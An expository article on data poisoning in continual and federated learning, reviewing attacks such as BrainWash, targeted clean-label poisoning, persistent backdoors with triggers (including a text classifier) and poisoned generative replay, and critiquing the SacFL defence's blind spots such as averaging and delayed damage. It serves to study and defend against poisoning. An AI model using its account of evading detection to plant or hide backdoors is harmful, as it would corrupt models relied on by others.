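# Detecting Poisoned Tasks by the Damage They Do to Earlier Tasks, and Limiting That Damage by Constraining Representation Drift

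## Learning tasks in sequence, and how poisoned data enters

Continual learning is the training of one machine learning model on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the full data of the earlier ones. Joint training, in which the model sees all the data together, generally gives a more accurate model. But it requires storing all the data and retraining whenever more arrives, which takes a lot of computation for a large network and is often impractical on a phone or a security camera. In continual learning, training on a new task tends to damage what the model learned from the old ones, and an attacker who controls the new task's data can make the damage much worse. *SacFL* (Zhong, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a system for continual learning on small devices, treats a large drop in accuracy on earlier tasks as a warning sign of an attack and responds by restraining the rest of the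 training.

### One network, five tasks

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A common experiment splits it into five tasks of two classes each. The model first learns to tell airplanes from automobiles, then birds from cats, deer from dogs, frogs from horses, and finally ships from trucks. While it trains on deer and dogs, it receives no images of airplanes.

The network has two parts. The encoder is the stack of shared layers that turns a photograph $x$ into a vector of features, $E(x)$, also called the representation. The decoder, or head, is the small output part that turns those features into a prediction. With a separate decoder $D_t$ for each task $t$, the prediction is $D_t(E(x))$. Zhong and colleagues take the last layer as the decoder and everything before it as the encoder, because when they trained a small network on five two-class tasks made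 from pictures of clothing, the last layer's parameters changed most as the task changed. A single layer also takes little memory, so a device can store one decoder per task and only one encoder.

The arrangement is fragile because the tasks share an encoder. During the third task, the training loss contains only deer and dogs, so it doesn't penalise changes that ruin the network's ability to recognise airplanes. The many small parameter changes don't mostly cancel out for old tasks, although *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that researchers in the 1980s at first hoped they would. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen found that simple networks lost old material so quickly and thoroughly that they called the effect catastrophic, and it is still known as catastrophic forgetting. A lack of capacity doesn't explain it, since the same network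 can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, measured how bad it gets on ten handwritten digits split into five pairs. A network that trained on the pairs in order, with no countermeasure, ended with 19.89% accuracy over all ten digits, against 98.17% for joint training. A network that got the last pair right and everything else wrong would score about 20%, so the earlier digits had essentially gone.

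Saving each task's decoder reduces this problem considerably. Suppose the defender stores the airplane/automobile decoder after the first task and never changes it. If accuracy on airplanes later falls, the encoder must have changed, so that it now turns the same photograph into different features that the old decoder no longer fits. This change in features is called representation drift. In the same digit experiment, with a separate output layer per pair and the network told which pair to choose from, plain sequential training scored 84.32%, against 99.67% for joint training (guessing would give 50%). Drift in the shared layers accounts for roughly all of that fifteen-point gap, and the experiment involved no attacker.

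A model needs some drift in order to learn, so drift can't be forbidden entirely. Methods that improve stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, tend to reduce plasticity, the ability to acquire new knowledge, and vice versa. At the extreme, a model with frozen weights can't learn anything new, but poisoned data also have no effect on it, as Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*.

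### What changes between tasks

The 20% and the 84% above come from the same digits in the same order, and differ because of what the network has to do at test time. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the classes seen so far, so it has to distinguish a deer from airplanes, cats and the rest. In task-incremental learning, it is also told which task the image belongs to, so it only has to decide between deer and dog. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the inputs change, for example to the same ten kinds of object photographed at night.

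Zhong and colleagues describe their split of classes into tasks as class-incremental. But their system answers a request by fetching the saved decoder for the relevant task, so someone has to know which task that is. By the definitions of van de Ven and colleagues, this is closer to the task-incremental case, the easiest of the three, which matters when comparing accuracies across papers. It doesn't affect the defensive test, because a defender checking the airplane decoder already knows which task it belongs to.

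Methods against forgetting fall into three broad groups. Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model's parameters, outputs or features move away from their earlier values. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. Methods with separate parameters reserve part of the network for each task, as the saved decoders do.

The penalty in the defence belongs to the first family, and this family depends heavily on the task being known. On CIFAR-100, a hundred image classes that van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias split into ten tasks, a method called learning without forgetting, which holds the network's outputs near their old values, reached 78.59% when the network knew the task. Joint training reached 78.78%. When the network had to choose among all hundred classes, the same method got 25.57% against 49.78%. (They had pre-trained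 the early layers and kept them frozen, which leaves less of the encoder free to drift.)

### Training across many devices

*SacFL* adds a second complication, federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without pooling their data. A round goes as follows, in the description of *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). The server picks some of the devices, called clients; each client trains the current model on its own data; the server collects the resulting updates, combines them and changes the shared model accordingly. In the simplest scheme the combination is a weighted average,

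$$W = \sum_i \alpha_i W_i,$$

where $W_i$ holds client $i$'s parameters and the weight $\alpha_i$ usually reflects how much data the client has. Zhong and colleagues simulate fifty clients. They also average over time: in ordinary operation the encoder that the server sends out is the mean of the current one and the final encoders of all earlier tasks. By the fifth task, then, the new encoder contributes a fifth of what the clients receive.

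The server never has access to the photographs, an exclusion that *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) calls deliberate. If one client's dog pictures are labeled "deer", the mislabeling has to be inferred from the model that the client returns. The server needs proxy data to test that model on earlier tasks, meaning stand-in examples that it has gathered elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues use public sources for this data.

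Clients typically send their models to the server unencrypted, as *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes. But a model can leak information about its training data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, 2016). *CQSA* (2026) observes that hiding individual updates also limits the server's ability to spot misbehaving clients. The test in *SacFL* needs access to an individual client's encoder, so it cannot run unmodified with secure aggregation.

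### Kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary inserts or modifies training examples. A poisoned task, which Zhong and colleagues call an adversarial task, is a new task whose training data an attacker has manipulated in this way. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker leaves the images unchanged but swaps some of their labels, for example labelling dogs as deer. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the images, often too slightly for a person to notice, but every label stays correct, so a check for wrong labels will find nothing. This method suits an attacker who supplies images to someone else's labelling process.

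A backdoor needs a trigger. For example, an attacker might add a small yellow square to some dog photographs and label them "deer", so that the model learns to associate the square with deer. The model then classifies any photograph with the square as a deer, but classifies other photographs normally.

The attacker's aim is separate from these methods of altering the data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which try to raise the error on all inputs, from targeted attacks, which try to cause errors on particular inputs. The distinction matters a lot for a defence that looks for lost accuracy. An indiscriminate attack on earlier tasks has to lower accuracy on them to succeed, but a successful backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, which gives the defence very little to detect.

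An adversary can also control the model's parameters directly, which is called model poisoning. In federated learning, for example, a malicious client can send the server any parameter values it chooses, so it doesn't need bad photographs.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Attackers range from white-box attackers, who know the training data, the network and the training procedure, to black-box attackers, who know almost nothing but may be able to query the finished model and see its answers. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but a defence that withstands a white-box attack has passed a worst-case test.

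In continual learning, it also matters how many tasks the attacker can reach. Pawlak and colleagues compare six earlier attacks on continual learners. Four require access to the data of several tasks, and four, not all the same ones, require access to the model. Their own attacker supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the other tasks or the model. This attacker seems the right starting point for a company that buys its data from several suppliers, since no supplier sees the others' data or knows when its own will be used.

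Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the attacker by the number $K$ of tasks it poisons out of $T$, its budget $M$ (a cap on the expected squared size of the perturbation in each poisoned task), and whether the perturbation shifts the data systematically in some direction or only adds zero-mean noise. The attacker knows the current model and dataset. They prove that if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the perturbations shift the data, there are cases in which no regularisation-based method can guarantee that the model converges, even when the budget is bounded and all the clean tasks come from the same distribution. The poisoned tasks become statistically indistinguishable from legitimate changes of task. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however long the sequence, a defence that detects and rejects suspicious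 tasks can restore the guarantee.

The ambiguity in the proof also arises in experiments. Zhong and colleagues add Gaussian noise to their data to simulate a harmless new domain, while Pawlak and colleagues simulate poisoning with standard image corruptions, including Gaussian noise. The amount of noise and the choice of images clearly matter, but the data don't reveal the sender's intentions.

### Why training in sequence is more exposed

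In joint training, a single supplier usually provides a small share of the data, and many standard defences rely on this by looking for examples that stand out from the clean majority. When CIFAR-10 is split into tasks, however, deer and dogs make up all of the third task, though they are only a fifth of the full dataset. A supplier who provides that task's data can poison every example in it, leaving no clean majority for comparison.

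Holding back part of the new data for validation doesn't help much either. In practice the defender splits the supplier's data into training and validation sets, so both contain the same corruption. Pawlak and colleagues found that poisoned tasks reached a reasonable validation accuracy but did much worse on clean test images, which a real defender wouldn't have.

The absence of old data also seems to make sequential training vulnerable to poisoning. In one experiment, Pawlak and colleagues blurred every image of one of the two classes in the third task. Under joint training, final accuracy on the four classes from the first two tasks barely moved, from 93.4% to 93.8%. Under sequential training with learning without forgetting, it fell from 62.3% to 43.8%. The jointly trained model kept training on clean images of earlier classes, such as airplanes and cats, so any change that worsened its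 predictions on them raised its loss. When sequential training used a memory buffer of 2,000 stored examples, accuracy on those four classes also barely changed, from 73.9% to 73.8%. This is good evidence that the missing old data are the weak point. However, only one task was poisoned, so the buffer's examples from earlier tasks were certain to be clean, a guarantee Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic.

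### Test the encoder, then restrain it

The defence in *SacFL* uses a little of the old data, called proxy data, to check for poisoning. After a client has trained on a new task for one pass, the server attaches the saved decoders of the earlier tasks to the client's updated encoder. It runs the proxy data through each combination, with airplanes and automobiles going through the first decoder and birds and cats through the second. It then compares the accuracies with those recorded earlier. Zhong and colleagues reason that a benign task should change the encoder only slightly, so a large fall in accuracy suggests poisoning. In the digit experiment, however, benign training also lowered accuracy by fifteen points, so the defence depends heavily on the threshold the defender chooses.

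If the alarm goes off, training continues with an added penalty that grows as the encoder's features move away from those it produced after the last benign task. The server also switches from plain averaging to Krum, a way of combining updates that is harder for a few bad clients to sway. Each client applies the penalty during its own local training, so a client under the attacker's full control can leave it out. The scheme therefore protects best against a client that runs the prescribed software on data someone else has poisoned.

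## What different poisoning attacks do to earlier tasks

The test in *SacFL* can only detect an attack that has lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by the time the server runs the test. Many published attacks do this, sometimes drastically. But some ruin a single earlier task without affecting the others, some plant a backdoor that ordinary test images don't activate, and some do no damage until the next task arrives. The papers that introduced these attacks didn't evaluate them against this test, so its performance has to be partly inferred from the accuracies they report.

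### Losses across all earlier tasks

An attacker who wants the model to forget as much as possible leaves the clearest trace. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) studies such an attacker, who has the model's current parameters and the newest task's data but no data from earlier tasks, and doesn't know which method the victim uses against forgetting. The attacker reconstructs rough substitutes for the old images from the model, then adds noise to the new images so that training on them raises the error on the substitutes. The labels stay correct. In one experiment, the earlier tasks lost 28.8 points of accuracy, about as much as when the attacker had the real old images, so deleting old data isn't much protection.

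They attacked five learners, all of which penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Each has a separate head per task, like the saved decoders in *SacFL*, which makes the results a reasonable guide to what the test would measure. The measure they use is backward transfer,

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(A_{T,i}-A_{i,i}\right),$$

where $A_{t,i}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, and $T$ is the newest task. A value of −10 means that the earlier tasks have lost ten points on average since the model learned them. The figures below are for CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. The attacker poisoned the tenth and could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the new task is in brackets.

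| Learner | Clean data | Reckless attack | Cautious attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 (68.3) | −29.1 (25.5) | −24.7 (42.2) | −12.2 (57.5) |
| AFEC | −2.9 (65.6) | −24.6 (36.9) | −24.2 (49.0) | −14.4 (52.4) |
| ANCL | −0.1 (81.5) | −30.4 (44.3) | −6.2 (53.8) | −3.6 (68.5) |
| MAS | −1.8 (62.6) | −17.9 (45.0) | −22.8 (50.7) | −9.6 (67.5) |
| RWALK | −6.0 (70.1) | −21.6 (53.5) | −32.5 (47.0) | −25.5 (48.8) |

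The reckless attacker tries only to make the learner forget earlier tasks. The cautious one also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high in case the victim is monitoring it. Even the cautious attack lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by more than 20 points for four of the five learners. Clean training lowered it by at most 6 points for those four, so a threshold that separates the two isn't hard to find.

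An attacker can make poisoning harder to detect by doing less damage, and can choose how much damage to give up. With pixel changes of at most 0.1, the cautious attack lowered EWC (elastic weight consolidation, the classic method of this kind) only to −9.5, and ANCL only to −0.9, which looks like ordinary forgetting.

At the 0.3 level, unoptimised random noise lowered RWALK's score by 25.5 points, more than the reckless attack did. A broken camera could therefore trigger the same alarm as an attacker, though the data are worth rejecting in either case.

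The damage doesn't shrink much when more tasks precede the poisoned one. When Abbasi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks and poisoned the tenth, fifteenth or twentieth, forgetting under EWC was 17.5, 14.6 and 14.0 points respectively, compared with about 2 points or less on clean data.

*BrainWash* needs a copy of the model. The image corruptions that Pawlak and colleagues studied in 2025 don't. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they blurred either one or both classes of the third task. These are the final accuracies on clean images, with learning without forgetting for the sequential training:

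| Training | Third task's images | Tasks 1–2 | Task 3 | Tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Clean | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| Joint | Both classes blurred | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 |
| Joint | One class blurred | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |
| In sequence | Clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| In sequence | Both classes blurred | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| In sequence | One class blurred | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |

Poisoning a task damages only that task when all tasks are trained jointly, but it also damages earlier and later tasks when they are trained in sequence. In sequential training, blurring one of the poisoned task's two classes does far more harm than blurring both. With one class blurred, the network can separate the classes by sharpness and doesn't need to learn what the objects look like. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that this false cue also makes later tasks harder to learn.

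The 18.5-point fall on the first two tasks probably overstates what a defender would find with saved decoders. The experiment was class-incremental, and after the attack the network predicted the class that had stayed sharp far too often. If that class is "dog", an airplane classified as a dog counts as an error here. The saved airplane/automobile decoder has no "dog" output, so some of those errors would disappear. Only the loss caused by encoder drift would remain.

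The pattern changes with more classes per task. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes split into six tasks, blurring every class of the fourth task did more harm than blurring half of them. Straight after the poisoned task, accuracy on the first three tasks was 21.2% with every class blurred, 32.5% with half blurred, and 39.8% with clean data. By the end of the sequence, ordinary forgetting had lowered the clean figure to 23.0%, and the poisoned runs had fallen to 12.5% and 17.5%, respectively. The gap between clean and poisoned runs was therefore wider just after the poisoned task, when *SacFL* runs its test, than at the end.

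In one variant, the attacker divided five different corruptions among half of the classes. Accuracy on the first three tasks stayed at 39.8%, but accuracy on later tasks was 6.7 points lower. A defender who checked only the earlier tasks would have judged this data harmless.

The test also works only if the model still remembers the earlier tasks. When the same group used EWC on CIFAR-10, the clean run finished with only 11.6% accuracy on the first two tasks, and blurring both classes of the third task raised this to 15.0%. The test also can't check the first task, because there are no earlier tasks or saved decoders at that point, yet poisoning this task did the most harm to the rest of training. Pawlak and colleagues think this matters less in practice, because a defender has more control over the first task than over any other.

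These simple attacks require the attacker to corrupt nearly all the data to do much damage, which helps the defender. Corrupting 80% of the images in half the classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them, and the mildest blur had almost no effect on the other tasks. Stronger regularisation in the learner increased the relative damage to earlier tasks and reduced the damage to later ones.

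### Losses on one chosen task

Some attackers want the model to fail at one particular thing, such as recognising one kind of vehicle, without causing other noticeable damage. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022) describes a clean-label attack on a single earlier task. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that explicitly tries to leave the other tasks unharmed. The assumed attacker in this second paper knows the current model, the method used against forgetting, and the training data of every task.

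The experiment used five tasks made from handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed way, and the fifth task was poisoned. When the attack targeted the first task, final accuracy on that task under EWC was 60.1%, compared with 90.3% without poison. Random noise of the same size left it at 86.6%. Accuracy on the second and third tasks fell by about two percentage points or less, and accuracy on the fourth and fifth hardly changed. When the attack targeted the second task instead, final accuracy on that task was 56.3% rather than 94.9%, and the first task stayed intact.

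To protect the other tasks, the attacker uses distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of another model, here its own earlier version. The attacker chooses noise that raises the error on the target task while keeping the model's outputs on the remaining tasks close to what they were. The three other earlier tasks lost 2.0 points on average with this constraint and 7.2 without it, compared with 1.3 in a run without poison. An attacker can therefore make the damage harder to find by using much the same method that defenders use against forgetting.

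Averaging over the earlier tasks hides this attack. Checking each task separately would show a 30-point drop, but the average over the four earlier tasks would fall by only about 8 points, and by under 2 if the sequence had twenty tasks. The per-task check requires no extra computation once the server has run the decoders.

The attack may not work as well on data other than shuffled digits. When Han and colleagues split the ten digits into pairs, the targeted tasks lost about 5 to 19 points of accuracy, and accuracy on the other tasks changed erratically. With one learner, an attack on the first task raised accuracy on the third from 30.1% to 42.4%. They attribute this to shapes that digits share, such as the strokes of 1 and 7. Photographs of animals also share features, so it may be hard to attack one task there without affecting others.

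In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) studied an attacker who knows and controls less. The attacker targets the first of five tasks by slightly altering a small share of the images in the fourth and fifth. The altered images keep their correct labels, but training on them pushes the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on mislabeled images from the first task would. In the weakest version, the attacker knows neither the model nor its architecture and has only a sample of data similar to the target task's. In most of these experiments, the learner used generative replay, in which a second model learns to generate images like those from earlier tasks for use in later training.

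On pairs of handwritten digits, poisoning 5% of the training data lowered accuracy on the first task from 87.1% to 65.7% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and to 63.7% when the attacker did not. No other task lost more than a fraction of a point. On house numbers from street photographs, the attack with full knowledge lowered accuracy on the first task from 71.0% to 59.8%. On CIFAR-10, the same attack lowered it from 78.3% to 75.6%, a drop too small for any sensible threshold to catch, but one that also does little damage.

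Label flipping did far more damage. When the attacker instead inserted old images with wrong labels, at the same 5% rate, accuracy on the first pair of digits fell to 4.3%. But this attack is easy to find by other means. In a test on rotated digits, a simple outlier filter at its most generous setting caught 98% of the flipped images and only 8% of those made by *PACOL*, so it tends to catch the more damaging attack and miss the less damaging one. The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-10, where the same filter caught only about a tenth of the flipped images unless it worked on the network's features.

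### Backdoors, and how a penalty can preserve them

Backdoors give the test little to detect, but in continual learning, later training tends to erase them. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, put three well-known backdoors into the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. At first, a trigger in the corner of the image made the network classify a dog as a cat. After two or three further tasks, the network's attention had moved from the trigger to the dog's face, and it classified the image as a dog again.

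They then designed two backdoors that last. In one, the attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss without seeing the data. In the other, the attacker controls the training of a single task and ties the trigger to the neurons that matter most for that task. These largely overlap with the neurons that change least afterwards. Both attackers can do more than someone who only supplies data.

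The single-task version succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs in most combinations of learner, network and dataset, and on 82% in the worst. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. With the larger of two networks, the drop averaged 4.3% for learners that penalise parameter changes and 6.5% for learners that use replay. Benign training on digit pairs lowered accuracy by fifteen points even with separate decoders, so the attack's smaller drop wouldn't stand out.

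The attack also works on text. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from twenty newsgroups, split into ten tasks, and added a baseball player's name to a tenth of the hockey posts in the first task. Across all ten tasks, the classifier labeled 93.4% of hockey posts containing that name as baseball. Average accuracy fell by less than one point per task, so a defender would learn almost nothing from clean stand-in examples.

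Constraining representation drift, the second half of the defence, could also help a backdoor survive. Guo and colleagues attribute the fading of ordinary backdoors to the size of the parameter changes that each new task brings. A model that learns the new task while staying closer to its old parameters keeps more of what it learned before, including any trigger. Learners that penalise change do stay closer to their old parameters. In a small network trained on pairs of digits, Guo and colleagues' measure of average parameter change was 3.93 for EWC, which penalises change, and 9.52 for A-GEM, a replay method.

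If a backdoor got through in the last task that the defender judged benign, the penalty in *SacFL* helps to preserve it, though how much is unclear. The measurements above are of parameters, whereas *SacFL* penalises changes in features, and a penalty computed on images without the trigger doesn't directly constrain how the encoder responds to the trigger. Learning without forgetting, which holds outputs near their old values, didn't stop the three ordinary backdoors from fading. So the penalty probably makes a backdoor fade more slowly. A slowly fading backdoor is still harmful, since even the ordinary backdoors worked on about three quarters of triggered inputs, averaged over the five tasks.

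### Damage that arrives later

*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes an attack on generative replay that delays the damage until the poisoned data are gone. The attacker has only the current task's data and substitute models trained on it. The attacker gives a quarter of the images a wrong label and a faint trigger that differs from image to image. The classifier learns to associate the wrong label only with the trigger, so it still classifies clean images correctly and the task looks fine.

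The generator is less exact. It tends to lose the irregular triggers but keep the wrong labels. Even when 90% of its training images carried an irregular trigger, only about 40% of the images it generated did. When the next task begins, the generator supplies mislabeled images without triggers, and training on them makes the classifier forget the old task. The attack fails when the trigger is a plain white square, because the generator reproduces the square accurately.

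On pairs of digits, accuracy on each task stayed near 100% while the model trained on it, then fell to around 25% once training moved on. On CIFAR-10, it fell to zero. Poisoning less data weakened the attack, though not consistently. With 5% of the data poisoned, old tasks kept more than 70% accuracy in one experiment but ended at 35% in another, where the attacker's substitute model had a different architecture from the victim's. Filtering outliers from the replayed images helped a little, but accuracy on old tasks still fell below 50%.

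A defender who tests earlier tasks detects this attack too late. The test finds nothing while the model trains on the poisoned task. It raises an alarm during the next task, whose data may come from an innocent supplier. Discarding that task and restoring the previous model wouldn't help, because the generator would still produce mislabeled images. Hu and Duan describe a related ambiguity, in which a large change in the model after several poisoned tasks may come from a benign task that is correcting it.

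*SacFL* stores decoders and doesn't use generative replay, so this exact attack doesn't apply to it. The attack could matter if a defender trained a generator instead of keeping real stand-in examples. The defender would then be checking earlier tasks against wrong labels.

In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) study learning blockers, poison that makes the current task or a future one hard to learn. They present attacks on the ability to learn new tasks as novel, but only the deliberate aim is new, because the blurred images of Pawlak and colleagues had already lowered accuracy on later tasks. In the simplest version, the attacker labels pictures of the digit 2 as "9" before the model has seen any nines. The data for the real nines are clean, but by the time they arrive the model has already learned to attach that label to twos.

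This attacker needs the data of one task and at least one label from another. Four of the six attacks also require access to the model and knowledge of the learning method. In more than 4,480 simulations on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Kluss and Bunzel found that an attacker could obstruct new learning and cause forgetting at the same time. Some of the learners they tested replay stored examples, which had protected earlier tasks against blurred images.

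In one of their designs, the attacker alters the new task's images so that learning them would require a large shift in the parameters, and the learner's own protection against forgetting then blocks the shift. The new task fails to train, while the earlier tasks may show no damage. A drift penalty adds the same kind of resistance, so it could make the attack more effective. A defender who tests only earlier tasks might attribute the new task's failure to difficult data.

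The following table sets out what each attacker needs and what a defender could expect to find in clean accuracy.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| *BrainWash*, Abbasi and colleagues | Current model, new task's data | Large losses on all earlier tasks; small ones if the attacker holds back |
| Image corruptions, Pawlak and colleagues | New task's data | Losses on earlier and later tasks; sometimes none on earlier ones at first |
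| Noise aimed at one task, Han and colleagues | Model, method, data of all tasks | 30 points or more on one task with shuffled digits, little elsewhere |
| *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler | New tasks' data and a sample like the target's; model optional | Roughly 10 to 25 points on one task with digits, under 3 on CIFAR-10 |
| Persistent backdoor, Guo and colleagues | Loss code, or control of one task's training | A few points at most in typical cases |
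| Poisoned replay, Kang and colleagues | Current task's data, substitute models | None until the next task, then severe |
| Learning blockers, Kluss and Bunzel | One task's data, another task's label; often the model | A current or later task that trains badly, with or without forgetting |

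## Testing a new encoder on earlier tasks

To measure how a new task has affected earlier ones, the server in *SacFL* needs material saved before the new task arrived. It keeps three pools: the shared encoder from the end of each task, which it mixes into later averages; each client's final decoder for each task; and the proxy data. The server also needs a record of each client's original accuracy on each task.

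The decoders need little storage. For ResNet-18, a common image network, one decoder takes up 21 KB, whereas methods that keep a copy of the whole model need 43.73 MB. The proxy images take up more space than the decoders (a hundred uncompressed CIFAR-10 images are about 300 KB), but they are stored on the server rather than on users' phones.

### Noticing that the task has changed

Nobody tells a surveillance camera that its data have changed, so in *SacFL* the client has to work this out. In every round after the first, the client trains the model it received for one epoch, meaning one pass through its local data. It then runs a sample $X$ of that data through the encoder as it was before the epoch and as it is afterwards, and computes

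$$\mathrm{Diff} = \lVert E_{\text{after}}(X) - E_{\text{before}}(X)\rVert_1 .$$

The Manhattan distance measures how far the features move by summing the absolute differences between corresponding features, and it requires no labels. While the task stays the same, the encoder already fits the data fairly well, so another epoch hardly moves the features, whereas unfamiliar data move them a lot. Zhong and colleagues also tried Euclidean and cosine distance, but both changed less when the task changed.

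With three tasks, the distance rose at each change from nearly 0 to over 20,000 on pictures of clothing, from nearly 0 to over 600 on CIFAR-10, and from about 5,000 to over 15,000 on Chinese news. The thresholds were set at 20,000, 600 and 15,000. A defender can't reuse these thresholds on another network, because the distance is a sum that grows with the number of features. They also come from the same runs they are supposed to separate, so they give little indication of how often the detector would misfire on a new sequence.

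When the distance passes the threshold, the client saves the previous task's decoder as it stood before the current round, starts a fresh one for the new task, and sends its updated encoder to the server for the attack test. By then the encoder has trained for an epoch with the old decoder attached, because the client had not yet detected the new task. In the CIFAR-10 sequence, the encoder first trains on deer and dogs through a decoder fitted to birds and cats. Some of the change in the encoder may come from this mismatch and not from the new data.

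The attack test runs only if the client reports a change. An attacker who controls the client can withhold that report, and poison added gradually to an existing task may never shift the features enough in one epoch to trigger one. The server could avoid both problems by testing every encoder it receives. A company that buys its data in batches can skip the detector, because it knows when a new batch begins.

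### Computing the degradation rate

Suppose client $z$ has moved on to task $j$. Zhong and colleagues number tasks from 0, so there are $j$ earlier ones. The server takes the client's encoder after its one epoch and attaches the decoder that client $k$ saved for task $t$. It runs the matching proxy data through the pair and records the new accuracy, $b_{k,t}$. If $a_{k,t}$ is the original accuracy of client $k$ on task $t$, the share of it that has disappeared under the new encoder is

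$$d_{k,t} = 1-\frac{b_{k,t}}{a_{k,t}}.$$

The server repeats this for all $K$ clients and all $j$ earlier tasks. The degradation rate of client $z$'s encoder is the mean of the results:

$$R_z = \frac{1}{Kj}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=0}^{j-1} d_{k,t}.$$

The average covers every client because clients can have different histories. In the experiments, each client draws its own random classes for each task, so one may start with airplanes and ships while another starts with cats and frogs. The test measures the harm that one client's encoder would do to all clients' earlier tasks. With fifty clients and four earlier tasks, the server has 200 decoders to try, but it only has to run the encoder once on each proxy image and can then apply the single-layer decoders to the resulting features.

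Suppose a single client has two earlier tasks of ten classes each. Accuracy on one falls from 0.90 to 0.45, a loss of 50%, and accuracy on the other falls from 0.80 to 0.60, a loss of 25%. The degradation rate is the mean of these losses, 37.5%. The server treats the new task as poisoned if the rate exceeds the defender's threshold. Zhong and colleagues use a threshold of 40%, so this task would narrowly pass, even though the model has lost half its accuracy on one earlier task.

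The server runs the test very early. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a task lasts 100 rounds of five local epochs, so the tested encoder has trained for one epoch out of as many as 500. Testing early limits how far the damage can spread, but an attack that builds up slowly could pass the test. *SacFL* doesn't repeat the test, although doing so every few rounds would add little overhead.

### Why a large loss should mean an attack

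The alarm rests on the assumption that a benign task changes the encoder too little to spoil the old decoders. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Zhong and colleagues found that the last layer changes most between tasks, but the earlier layers could still change enough to hurt an old decoder. Their shift detector even depends on a benign new task changing the encoder's features sharply. Both can be true, since the detector uses features of the new images and the old decoders need stable features for the old images. But they also measured losses of up to 39% from benign tasks, so a large loss is a reason to suspect an attack but not proof of one.

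*SacFL* measures accuracy loss against the accuracy when a task was first learned, which can make a benign new task look more harmful than it is. Suppose accuracy on airplanes and automobiles was 0.90 when the model learned them, fell to 0.70 over several benign tasks, and is 0.60 after the newest task's first epoch. The loss is 33% relative to the original 0.90 but 14% relative to the 0.70 just before the new task, and only the drop from 0.70 can be due to the new data. To judge the new task alone, the server can run the same proxy data through the encoder it sent to the client and use that accuracy as the baseline.

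### What the average hides

If there are ten earlier tasks and accuracy on one falls from 0.90 to 0.30 while the other nine stay the same, the model has lost two thirds of its accuracy on that task, but the degradation rate is only 6.7%. The attack of Han and colleagues is meant to produce this pattern. Averaging over clients can dilute the loss further. With fifty clients and ten tasks, the average has 500 terms, so completely losing a task that only one client ever had would raise the rate by 0.2 percentage points.

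Gains can also cancel losses, because a task whose accuracy rises contributes a negative number. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose accidentally from 30.1% to 42.4%. This would count as a degradation of −41% and cancel a 41% loss on another task. Setting negative terms to zero prevents this.

Using the worst task instead of the mean fixes the dilution but is noisier. With 100 proxy images and a true accuracy of 0.90, the measured accuracy has a standard error of three points, so the lowest of ten such measurements will typically be four or five points too low by chance. That error is small compared with a fall of sixty points, so the threshold for the worst task can be set well above the noise. The mean is still useful for detecting attacks that do moderate damage to every task. Both numbers come from the same accuracies, so it makes sense to use both, each with its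 own threshold.

The choice between relative and absolute losses is less clear-cut. A relative loss treats a fall from 0.20 to 0.10 as equal to a fall from 0.90 to 0.45, although the first might be only five or ten images in a small proxy set. An absolute loss avoids that, but it stays small even when a model that was already weak on a task becomes useless at it.

Neither takes account of guessing, which matters a great deal when tasks are small. If a decoder has only two outputs, an encoder that has forgotten everything will still score about 0.50. A fall from 0.90 to 0.50 is a degradation of 44%, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.50 is 37.5%. With a threshold of 40%, then, a two-class task that started at 0.80 could be completely forgotten without setting off the alarm. (Zhong and colleagues report rates of up to 70% on two-class tasks, so either their decoders have outputs for other classes too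 or the attacks pushed accuracy below chance.) A simple correction is to divide by the accuracy that the task could lose,

$$\frac{a-b}{a-c},$$

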